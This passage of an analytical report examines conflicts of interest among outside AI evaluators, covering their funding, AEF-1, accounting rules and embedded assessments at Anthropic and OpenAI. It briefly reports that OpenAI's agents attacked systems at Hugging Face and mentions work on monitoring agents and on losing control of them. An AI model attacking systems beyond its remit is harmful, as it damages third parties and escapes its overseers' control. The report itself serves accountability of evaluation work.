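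None of the access programs these projects used offers long-term access that renews automatically. OpenAI doesn't disclose how long access through its researchers' program lasts, and renews it at its own discretion. Amazon's research credits last 12 months. An evaluator that wants to test the next model therefore has to apply again to a company it may have just criticized. None of the commercial programs publishes its rules on what researchers may publish.

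Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests that an international network of government AI safety institutes ran between November 2024 and July 2025. In 29 records, one for each institute in each test it joined, they noted whether the institute led the work, added new parts or only translated and analyzed, and whether it ran any models itself. The leading institutes ran the models in every test.

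An evaluator can depend on another evaluator as well as on the company under test. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 test of agents, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The automated graders disagreed with people most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but they didn't control the graders. Lack of money doesn't fully explain this dependence, because there is no record of Canada's institute running models in any of the tests either.

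The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles, and a role missing from a report may still have existed. The 12 projects aren't a representative sample, and two of them are also among the three joint tests in the study's other half. Adan and colleagues couldn't see private contracts and didn't compare scores from dependent and independent evaluators. Their study shows that many evaluators could lose their access, but it doesn't show that any softened a finding to keep it.

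### Hoping for a job

The person who writes the report may want to work for the company she is testing, so her incentives can differ from her employer's. Suppose a job there would pay $250,000 a year more than her current one, which is worth about $948,000 over five years at the same 10% discount rate. If a harsh report lowers her chance of getting the job by 5 percentage points, it costs her about $47,000 on average. She faces this loss even if her employer charges nothing and never needs the company's help again. If the report carries only her employer's name, she may also lose little when someone finds it too lenient.

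A harsh report might instead improve her chances of being hired, in which case λ would be negative. An evaluator who finds a fault that the company's own engineers missed has shown the skill that companies hire testers for. The effect could depend on whether she reports the fault privately, which helps the company fix it, or publishes it just before a launch.

The available evidence concerns people who already have a job at the company, a stronger tie than hoping for one. Uhura, one of the African projects, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Adan and colleagues report that several Uhura co-authors worked for OpenAI and that OpenAI supplied free credits, but did not examine whether this affected the results.

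*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among 409 industry-sponsored clinical trials, the results favored the sponsor in 91.5% of those with at least one author from industry and 78.8% of those without. The results also favored the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry, compared with about 80% of those with mixed funding. The trials with industry authors and the trials funded only by industry probably overlap, so the figures don't show how much the authors' jobs mattered.

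To measure the effect of job prospects, researchers would have to record which evaluators later joined a company they had tested. They could then compare the scores those people gave before leaving with their colleagues' scores for the same product.

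## What counts as financial independence

An evaluator that wants a client's next contract, free computing credits or a job at the company it tests has a reason to be lenient. No rule could remove every such reason, because every evaluator needs income and most competent ones know people in the industry. Rule-makers therefore have to decide which ties disqualify an evaluator, which it may keep if it discloses them, and which to ignore.

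These decisions are starting to have legal consequences for AI evaluators. Under SB 813, which California passed in September 2026, a private body that assesses AI systems must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods to earn a state designation as an independent verification organization (IVO). Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues, who survey these laws, point out that in many of the bills, legislators acknowledge a lack of standards for assessing the assessors and rely on existing guidance instead.

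### Eight ties and the rules on them

An evaluator can own no shares in an operator and still get most of its income from that operator, so a single test of independence isn't enough. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, likewise treats safeguards as protections against different threats.

The most detailed rules on financial independence apply to accountants who audit companies' financial statements. In the US these are the SEC's Rule 2-01 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and many other countries use or adapt an international code of ethics for accountants. More recently, Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act set rules for audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and New York City set rules for auditors who check automated hiring tools for bias.

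AI evaluators have also written their own standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1) in December 2025. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, added some stricter terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies.

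| Tie | Company audits | EU platform audits and New York hiring-tool audits | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | SEC: the audit firm and the people on the audit may own no shares in the client, and the client may own none in the firm | EU: no conflict of interest with the platform or connected companies. New York: no direct or material indirect financial interest | AEF-1: the tested company may not control the evaluator |
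| Contingent fees | SEC and accountants' code: banned | EU: banned. New York: no specific rule | Letter: banned |
| Fee dependence | Code: safeguards above 15% of the firm's fees. SEC: no percentage | No percentage | AEF-1: no financial control by the tested company |
| Other services | SEC and Sarbanes-Oxley: a list of banned services, including bookkeeping, valuation and management | EU: none on the audited matters for 12 months before and after. New York: no part in using, developing or distributing the tool | Letter: no other significant business with frontier AI companies |
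| Past, present and promised jobs | SEC and Sarbanes-Oxley: one year between working on a client's audit and taking a top finance job there. Code: staff must report job talks | New York: no employment relationship during the audit | AEF-1: disclose simultaneous jobs at the tested company or its direct competitors |
| Family | SEC: no shares for spouses and dependents; no accounting or top management jobs at the client for parents, siblings and children | No specific rule | AEF-1: recusal for direct equity in the immediate family |
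| Donors' holdings | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Competitors' stakes | No specific rule | No specific rule | AEF-1: disclose |

Under the SEC's general rule, an auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't judge impartially. A tie can therefore disqualify an auditor even if the SEC's detailed rules don't list it. New York's rules also begin with a general requirement, that the auditor can exercise "objective and impartial judgment".

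The SEC bars an auditor from working on a client's audit if she owns even one share in the client, although one share hardly gives her a reason to cheat. A limit of zero avoids arguments about how many shares are too many.

Banning evaluators from owning shares in a company can leave a larger temptation in place, such as the hope of a job there. If an evaluator owns $50,000 of a company's shares and a harsh report lowers the price by 5%, she loses $2,500. The evaluator in the earlier example who hoped for a job at the company stood to lose about $47,000. Shares can be the larger temptation for former employees of AI companies, because someone with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 from the same 5% fall.

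### How much work the 15% threshold does

The accountants' code has the only numerical limit on fee dependence in the table. If an audit firm gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed company, bank or other client of public interest for two years in a row, it must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues the second year's opinion. If this continues for five years, the firm must resign, with narrow exceptions. For other clients the threshold is 30% over five years. The code thus treats dependence as a problem that builds up, and a firm can keep a client for some time after crossing the threshold.

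The earlier arithmetic on leniency gives a rough idea of what a 15% limit would achieve for AI evaluators. An evaluator with equally valuable clients needs at least seven of them to stay under the limit, since each then provides about 14.3% of its income. If a harsh report again puts half of one client's value at risk, and exposure would cost the evaluator the other six clients, leniency pays when

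0.5 × V > q × 6 × V

where V is the value of one client and q is the chance of detection. Leniency is then profitable whenever q is below 8.3%. With two clients, the figure was 50%. A 15% limit therefore helps a great deal, but it wouldn't deter a purely self-interested evaluator if only 5% of lenient reports came to light. That would take more than eleven equal clients, each providing less than about 9% of its income.

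Evaluators of AI developers may have too few potential clients to keep each one under 15% of their income. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as examples of AI developers. An evaluator paid only by these seven companies would need nearly equal amounts from all of them to stay under the limit. There are far more agent operators, so an evaluator that tests customer-service agents could meet the limit more easily.

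### What AEF-1 forbids and what it leaves to disclosure

AEF-1 covers much more than money. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, for an evaluation to be credible, evaluators need adequate technical access, which means at least being able to send the system open-ended queries and ideally being able to inspect the model's internals. They also need enough computing power to explore unexpected results, enough time, and the freedom to choose the scope and methods and to present the results.

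The main financial prohibition is in section 2.2, which requires that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The system provider is the company under test. An operator that owned 10% of an evaluator, or supplied 40% of its income, might have a lot of influence over it without controlling it in the ordinary sense.

Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict of interest policy and follow it. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a rule that bars people from working on an evaluation if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the company being tested. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including whether a competitor of the tested company owns part of the evaluator and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the tested company or a direct competitor.

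Since each evaluator writes its own policy, two evaluators that both follow AEF-1 can have quite different rules. Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with section 2.3. The policy bars people from an evaluation if they work for the developer or have a "significant financial interest" in it, either directly or through a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependent. It doesn't define "significant", though it does define "direct equity", a term that doesn't appear in its rules.

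Other evaluators limit which payments they accept. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on an evaluation's outcome, as well as grants or investments from companies that Apollo evaluates. It allows the evaluation contract itself, for which Apollo wants clients to pay a fair market price. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its policy is to mitigate other conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

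The companies under test have their own definitions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators and defines it as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. The operational part, read strictly, is hard for any embedded evaluator to meet. METR, for example, has employee-like access at Anthropic and can't do its work there without Anthropic's cooperation.

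### The criticisms of AEF-1

Researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 is full of loopholes that ordinary conflict of interest policies closed long ago. He notes that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the equivalent policy for medical journals is about one. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, around a third are self-citations, and he found no engagement with the large literature on conflicts of interest. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, he traced the Forum members' ties to AI companies and wealthy donors.

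He illustrates the loopholes with an invented family. A brother and sister found an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organization with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity to replace what he gave up. He also worries that he won't be invited to do the next evaluation if his report is critical. He writes a favorable report and takes the job.

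Bak-Coleman claims that no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts. That is narrower than saying that AEF-1 permits them. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and a job offer from the company under test is plainly such a conflict. But an evaluator who wants to keep a job offer quiet can more easily ignore this general requirement than a direct question.

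#### Jobs before and after the evaluation

AEF-1's question about employment covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering an offer from it can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

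He gives three examples. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists them as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. They later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o. A third person left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, but that report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his recent job at OpenAI.

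The quoted question supports the criticism in all three cases. The METR example also shows that an evaluator can go beyond the checklist. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and someone who read only the checklist would have missed them. None of the examples includes evidence that the person's ties changed a finding.

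Accountants' rules are stricter here but not absolute. The international code requires audit staff to tell their firm when they start negotiating a job with a client, so that the firm can take them off the audit or review their work. Under the SEC's rule, a former employee of the client may join the audit firm, as long as she can't influence the audit of any period when she worked for the client. A similar rule for AI evaluators would bar a former OpenAI employee from testing models that OpenAI built while she worked there, but let her test later ones.

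#### Competitors that own part of the evaluator

Section 2.2 mentions only the company under test. Bak-Coleman points out that the section would therefore allow OpenAI to control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and vice versa.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced in November 2026 as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

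If an operator's competitor owns a stake in the evaluator, that would tend to lower the operator's score, while client fees tend to raise it. Anthropic, an investor in Goodfire, could gain if a Goodfire report made OpenAI look unsafe. Goodfire could expect to gain only if it thought Anthropic would reward it, for example by investing more, and it would risk losing OpenAI and other clients if they thought its reports were unfair. The size of the stake also matters, since a small shareholder has little say in what a company does.

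Bak-Coleman's reading of section 2.2 is correct, and the Forum's own letter is stricter. Under the letter, embedded evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which covers competitors as well as the company under test. Whether the letter would rule out Goodfire depends on what "owned" means, because a minority investor owns part of a company but usually doesn't govern it.

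AI evaluators could copy a compromise from medicine. When US heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one in the guidelines can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a firm that takes money from Anthropic could help find faults in an OpenAI model but leave the overall judgment to others.

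#### Family and friends

Restrictions on equity held by immediate family typically cover spouses and dependents, so the brother in Bak-Coleman's story could give his shares to his sister without triggering them.

The SEC's rule has much the same gap for shares. It bans any investment in the client by an auditor's spouse or dependents, but a sister's holding disqualifies the auditor only if it is more than 5% of the client or gives her control. The rule also says an auditor isn't independent if a parent, sibling or child has a top management role at the client, so the SEC would disqualify the brother in the story because his sister runs the company. Bak-Coleman's criticism is therefore stronger for relatives who run an AI company than for relatives who own a few of its shares. Friends aren't on the SEC's list, so only the general test applies to them.

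#### Future access

Bak-Coleman's fourth complaint is that AEF-1, which examines one evaluation at a time, can't address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Adan and colleagues make the related point that AEF-1 presupposes the evaluator has enough access to do the assessment. They ask instead whether an evaluator can get that access on its own terms and keep it from one model to the next.

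The complaint is right, but it applies to every rule in the table. Disclosure would not help, because every evaluator could say that it hopes to be hired again. Banning that hope would be useless, and if repeat work were banned, the company would lose an evaluator that had learned about its systems. The EU lets an auditor work for the same platform for up to ten consecutive years, so the auditor could still worry about its next contract for much of that time. The practical solution is to have someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

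#### Donors who own AI shares

The last loophole Bak-Coleman lists is that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his story, a father's charity pays for the evaluation of a company the father may have invested in.

Accountants' rules offer no model for handling donations, because audit firms are funded by fees and don't have donors. Transluce's policy partly closes this gap. Under it, Transluce reports the share of its income that comes from developers and their employees, but it counts as employees only people who worked for a developer when they donated. The total would leave out outside investors, as well as a donor who had left a developer a month earlier and still held shares worth millions.

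### The case for looser rules

Strict bans exclude some qualified auditors, which is a problem if there are few of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes barring lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, while letting others on the team disclose their holdings instead. AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, led the paper, which lists increasing the number of auditors quickly without lowering their quality among the field's most urgent challenges.

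Suppose there are 200 qualified experts, and 120 of them hold shares in or recently worked for one of six developers, 20 for each developer. If the rule excludes only people with ties to the company under test, 180 experts can work on each evaluation. If it also excludes people with ties to competitors, as Bak-Coleman's criticism might suggest, only the 80 with no ties are left. They could probably handle a few audits but not frequent audits of all six companies, and they may know less about how developers work.

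A ban for lead auditors alone would be much easier to meet, because a team of ten needs only one lead. But the other nine might choose the tests, run them and write the first draft. A lead auditor without shares may not notice if a colleague with $2 million in shares has dropped an embarrassing result. Recusing shareholders from decisions about scope and conclusions, as in the heart guidelines, would reduce this risk more without losing their expertise.

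In addition to disclosure, Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms in either direction, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and new ways to pay auditors. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, to which the rules would apply, although the paper states that being listed doesn't mean endorsing every claim in it.

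METR uses a "reasonable person" test to decide which ties count as conflicts. Under tests of this kind, a tie counts if a sensible outsider who knew the facts would doubt the evaluator's impartiality. This can include an old friendship or a pending job offer that no checklist mentions, and exclude a trivial tie. The SEC's general test for auditors is similar, but the SEC can overrule the auditor. An evaluator that applies the test to itself has to imagine how its ties look to an outsider, and experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that people are poor judges of their own bias.

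### Why disclosure may not remove the bias

Readers can learn from a disclosure that a conflict exists, but seldom how much it changed the score. For example, two evaluators might each report a resolution rate of 85% and disclose that the operator paid them, when the first was scrupulous and the true rate is 85%, but the second was lenient and the true rate is 75%. A shop that sees the same disclosure from both might subtract 5 points from each score, which would make the first 5 points too low and leave the second 5 points too high.

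Real disclosures are just as hard to use. In an unusually open disclosure, Transluce reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. But a reader of a Transluce report on an Anthropic model can't use the 32% to calculate how much to correct for bias. The correction might even go in the wrong direction if the donors include critics of their own employer.

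People also tend to correct too little for a disclosed conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers guess the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. When these advisers had to disclose how they were paid, they gave higher estimates than when they didn't, possibly because they felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were worse than without the disclosure.

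The experiment was artificial, and its advisers had no reputation to protect. A professional evaluator might become more careful after disclosing a conflict, because readers will read the report more critically. Disclosure also helps buyers who can choose another evaluator or ask for a second test, but a furniture shop that has only one report can't do either.

A disclosure form can also reassure readers more than it should, because a row of "No" answers suggests independence even when the questions were too narrow, as with the evaluator in job talks with Anthropic. A broader question about "any job, contract or offer in the past four years, or under discussion" would take no longer to answer.

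### Three invented evaluators

Three evaluators offer to test the invented operator's customer-service agent. None of them charges a contingent fee or owns shares in the operator.

The first is a university group with a budget of $400,000 a year, including $40,000 in free computing credits from the developer whose model the agent uses. The operator gives the group nothing, so AEF-1's ban on control by the system provider probably isn't an issue. The developer still has a stake in the score because it collects a fee whenever the agent calls its model. The credits are 10% of the budget, which would be below the accountants' 15% threshold even if they counted as fees.

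Whether the group could replace the credits matters more. If it could buy the same computing power for $40,000 a year, a harsh report would put at most that amount at risk each year. Early access to unreleased models would be much harder to replace. A two-year grant of credits that the developer couldn't withdraw would count as the group's own resource under Adan and colleagues' rule, though the group would still have to think about renewal. Readers would know about the tie if the group disclosed the credits in the research that used them, as Transluce does.

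The second evaluator is a nonprofit that gets $1.8 million of its $3 million budget (60%) from a single foundation, which holds $400 million of shares in the same developer. The foundation therefore has a stake in the developer's success, but the evaluator still passes almost every test in the table because it takes no money from the operator or the developer and none of its staff own shares.

How much this matters depends on which product is being tested. A report on one operator's agent will hardly affect the developer's value. A report that the developer's main model is unsafe might lower that value by 0.5%, which would cost the foundation $2 million, more than its yearly grant. The evaluator is therefore nearly independent when it tests the customer-service agent, but much less so when it tests the developer's model. It should disclose the foundation's holdings in both cases. To test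 the model, it should also find other funding, or else leave the work to someone else. The foundation could also sell the shares.

The third evaluator charges the operator $60,000 for a test and then offers to fix whatever it found for $150,000. If a low score raises the chance of selling the repairs from 10% to 60%, the low score is worth an extra $75,000 on average, more than the fee for the test. This gives the evaluator a reason to score too harshly. After the repairs, it has a reason to score the retest too leniently, to show that its advice worked. Both biases make the reported improvement look larger than it is.

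This arrangement fails under most of the rules. The EU would bar a platform auditor from selling services on the audited matters for a year before and a year after the audit. The SEC and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also ban a list of services, because auditors shouldn't check their own work. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Act and oppose letting evaluators sell repair advice to the companies they assess. Disclosure would do little, since a shop that knew about both contracts still couldn't tell whether the first score was too low or the second too high. The evaluator can still be useful to the operator if it includes every failed conversation in its report and leaves the repairs to another firm.

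## How current AI evaluators are paid and what they may publish

The nonprofit METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to study their unreleased models, and they can remove material from its reports. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate Anthropic's models, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use them.

The table compares the main kinds of evaluator. Nearly all of them test developers' models, so few would test an operator's customer-service agent.

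| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who picks the tests | Who can edit or hold back results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (nonprofit) | Donors, the UK AI Security Institute, a small European AI Office contract | The developer | METR, within an agreed scope | The developer can remove non-public information |
| Transluce (nonprofit) | Donors, including AI companies' employees | The developer, for internal material | Transluce, within an agreed scope | In its current pilot, OpenAI can request redactions |
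| Epoch AI (nonprofit), for FrontierMath | OpenAI commissioned problems | Nobody, for models already on sale | Epoch AI | Epoch AI publishes scores freely but needs permission to share OpenAI's problems |
| Apollo Research (company) | Clients, among others | The developer | Apollo, within an agreed scope | In its current pilot, OpenAI can request redactions |
| Arena (company) | Its commercial business | Developers, for unreleased models | Visitors, who write the prompts and vote | Developers can keep pre-release results private |
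| Accenture (consultancy) | Anthropic | Anthropic | The two companies agreed on the areas | No settled standard |
| UK and US government institutes | Taxpayers | The developer, by voluntary agreement | The institute, under the government's priorities | The government, and the developer if their agreement allows it |

### Donors, customers and free tokens

In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its list of supporters includes foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and several individuals, but gives no amounts. By the accountants' 15% threshold, a reader would want to know about any donor who committed more than about $10.7 million. Some of those details may stay private, because METR (2026) includes funding among the kinds of information it sorts into six levels of confidentiality.

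METR also uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies, meaning free use of their models. It could probably afford to pay for the tokens, but it still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models.

This dependence has already affected how METR works. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this influenced the design of a pilot with several companies, including a rule that let any of them drop out silently. The companies had no right to approve the report, and METR sent them a draft a week ahead only as a notice. But silent exits can distort the overall results. Suppose five companies would score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on some safety measure, an average of 70. If the bottom two leave and nobody may mention it, the published average is 80.

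Transluce accepts donations from AI companies' employees and publishes the share of its revenue that comes from them, so readers can see how much it depends on these donors. METR refuses such donations, but readers can't see how much it depends on the donors it does have.

Evaluators that sell products can gain from harsh results as well as lenient ones. Apollo Research works on monitoring AI systems and promotes a product called Watcher. Alarming findings help sell Watcher if its buyers are companies worried about misbehaving agents. But if the buyers are the developers that Apollo evaluates, Apollo also has a reason not to upset them.

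Artificial Analysis and Vals AI publish benchmark results, and their conflict of interest depends on who their customers are. A business paying for help choosing a model wants accurate rankings, while a paying developer wants to rank highly. The heads of both companies signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter opposing "other significant commercial business" between evaluators and frontier AI companies. But the letter applies only to evaluators who work inside those companies, so it wouldn't affect public rankings.

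A furniture shop is more likely to deal with a consultancy than with any of these. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that many companies, including the defense contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how much a model's answers vary with the wording of the prompt. His criticism is fair, though Booz Allen would benefit if clients wanted more thorough testing. A consultancy's independence depends more on whether its client is the shop or the operator than on its size or fame.

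### Two proposals on the same day

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to make a slowdown verifiable. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised evaluators at Anthropic about as much access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day. Both companies were under pressure because OpenAI's agents had recently attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

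In an *embedded assessment*, the evaluator works inside the company and can also see how it trains the model and talk to the people who train it, while an evaluator who tests the model from outside sees only its answers.

Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter with five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and control their own reports.
2. Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise, and they may reveal where they disagree.
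3. Evaluators can publish their findings, evidence and terms, subject to a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests such as security and privacy.
4. Companies can't punish evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding doesn't depend on pleasing them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

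The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the leaders of Transluce, and a METR employee. Transluce and METR could get more work under these rules, and the ban on other business with AI companies would exclude large consultancies, which compete for the same role. The ban may still be justified, since the SEC restricts what auditors can sell for similar reasons.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator would not have met that condition. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), published the same day as the letter, announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead attacks on Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, check whether the models behave as intended, and test safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026)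 reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, though it conceded that pooled or government money would be better, and neither was available yet.

Accenture was already Anthropic's largest customer for Claude Code, its coding agent. In December 2025, the two companies had formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would get training on its Claude models.

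Accenture hardly depends on the evaluation money. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion in five equal yearly payments, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Its consulting work with Claude matters more. If each of the 30,000 trained staff billed clients just $50,000 a year for that work, Accenture would earn $1.5 billion a year, more than seven times the evaluation money. A report that scared businesses away from Claude would put some of that consulting revenue at risk.

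Accenture is a customer and business partner of Anthropic, which makes it a poor choice for the only evaluator, and Anthropic soon added others. Still, Anthropic argues that Accenture understands how businesses use AI in practice, which a small research group may not. Accenture also has a stake in accuracy, because its clients would suffer if it vouched for a model that then failed them.

In its October 15 update, Anthropic named Accenture, METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and reported early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture could meet the financial part of Anthropic's definition of independence because the money from evaluations is such a small share of its income. Unlike the Forum's letter, the definition doesn't mention evaluators that are also customers or business partners.

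### OpenAI's pilots

In November, OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also introduced protocols on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and publication. The evaluators' own announcements have more detail on what they may do.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
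|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff in Anthropic's offices | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and records |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information, in METR's November report | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
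| What the evaluator can reveal about that | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | How removals affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce will publish which requests it made and which OpenAI turned down.

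OpenAI therefore has no fee to withhold, but it could withhold access that Transluce wants. The two have agreed that they intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. The six-week pilot should end in mid-January, so Transluce may be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the fuller assessment. If OpenAI signed the agreement for that assessment before reading the first report, Transluce would have less reason to soften the report.

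Goodfire's role is harder to describe as independent evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the role, in which Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no. Such an offer is like a job offer to the whole firm. Goodfire's refusal suggests that it wasn't eager to sell, but an evaluator's owners could still hope for a better offer later.

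METR has more freedom to choose its tests. It plans to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and it sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed limits. OpenAI chose the run, but its size makes it hard to accuse OpenAI of picking an easy one.

#### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics have compared the pilots with Altman's pledge of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

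An evaluator who may talk only to employees the company has approved will hear less. Suppose 10 of 1,000 employees know about a problem. If the company approved 30 employees at random, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one of them knew. Approving people who work on the relevant system would raise that chance, but a company that wanted to hide the problem could reduce it to zero. Employees may also be less willing to raise a concern if the evaluator has to tell their employer first.

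OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, pointed out that the company is giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilots but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that they fall short, writing that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI allowed its evaluators to say this publicly.

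### Who controls the report

Amodei's original proposal let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary information, but did not let it redact a finding just because it was unfavorable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

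Under its arrangement with METR, Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. News reports differed in which term they emphasized. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed the lack of a veto, while EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), stressed Anthropic's power to require redactions. A report that METR published on November 5 shows how the two terms work together.

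The report assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

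According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, and some people called for new regulation. So Anthropic doesn't seem to have used redaction to suppress bad news. But readers couldn't check METR's reasoning against the removed evidence. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have disagreed. When evidence is secret, readers can't use it to catch a biased evaluator and have to trust the evaluator instead, so the evaluator's own conflicts of interest matter more.

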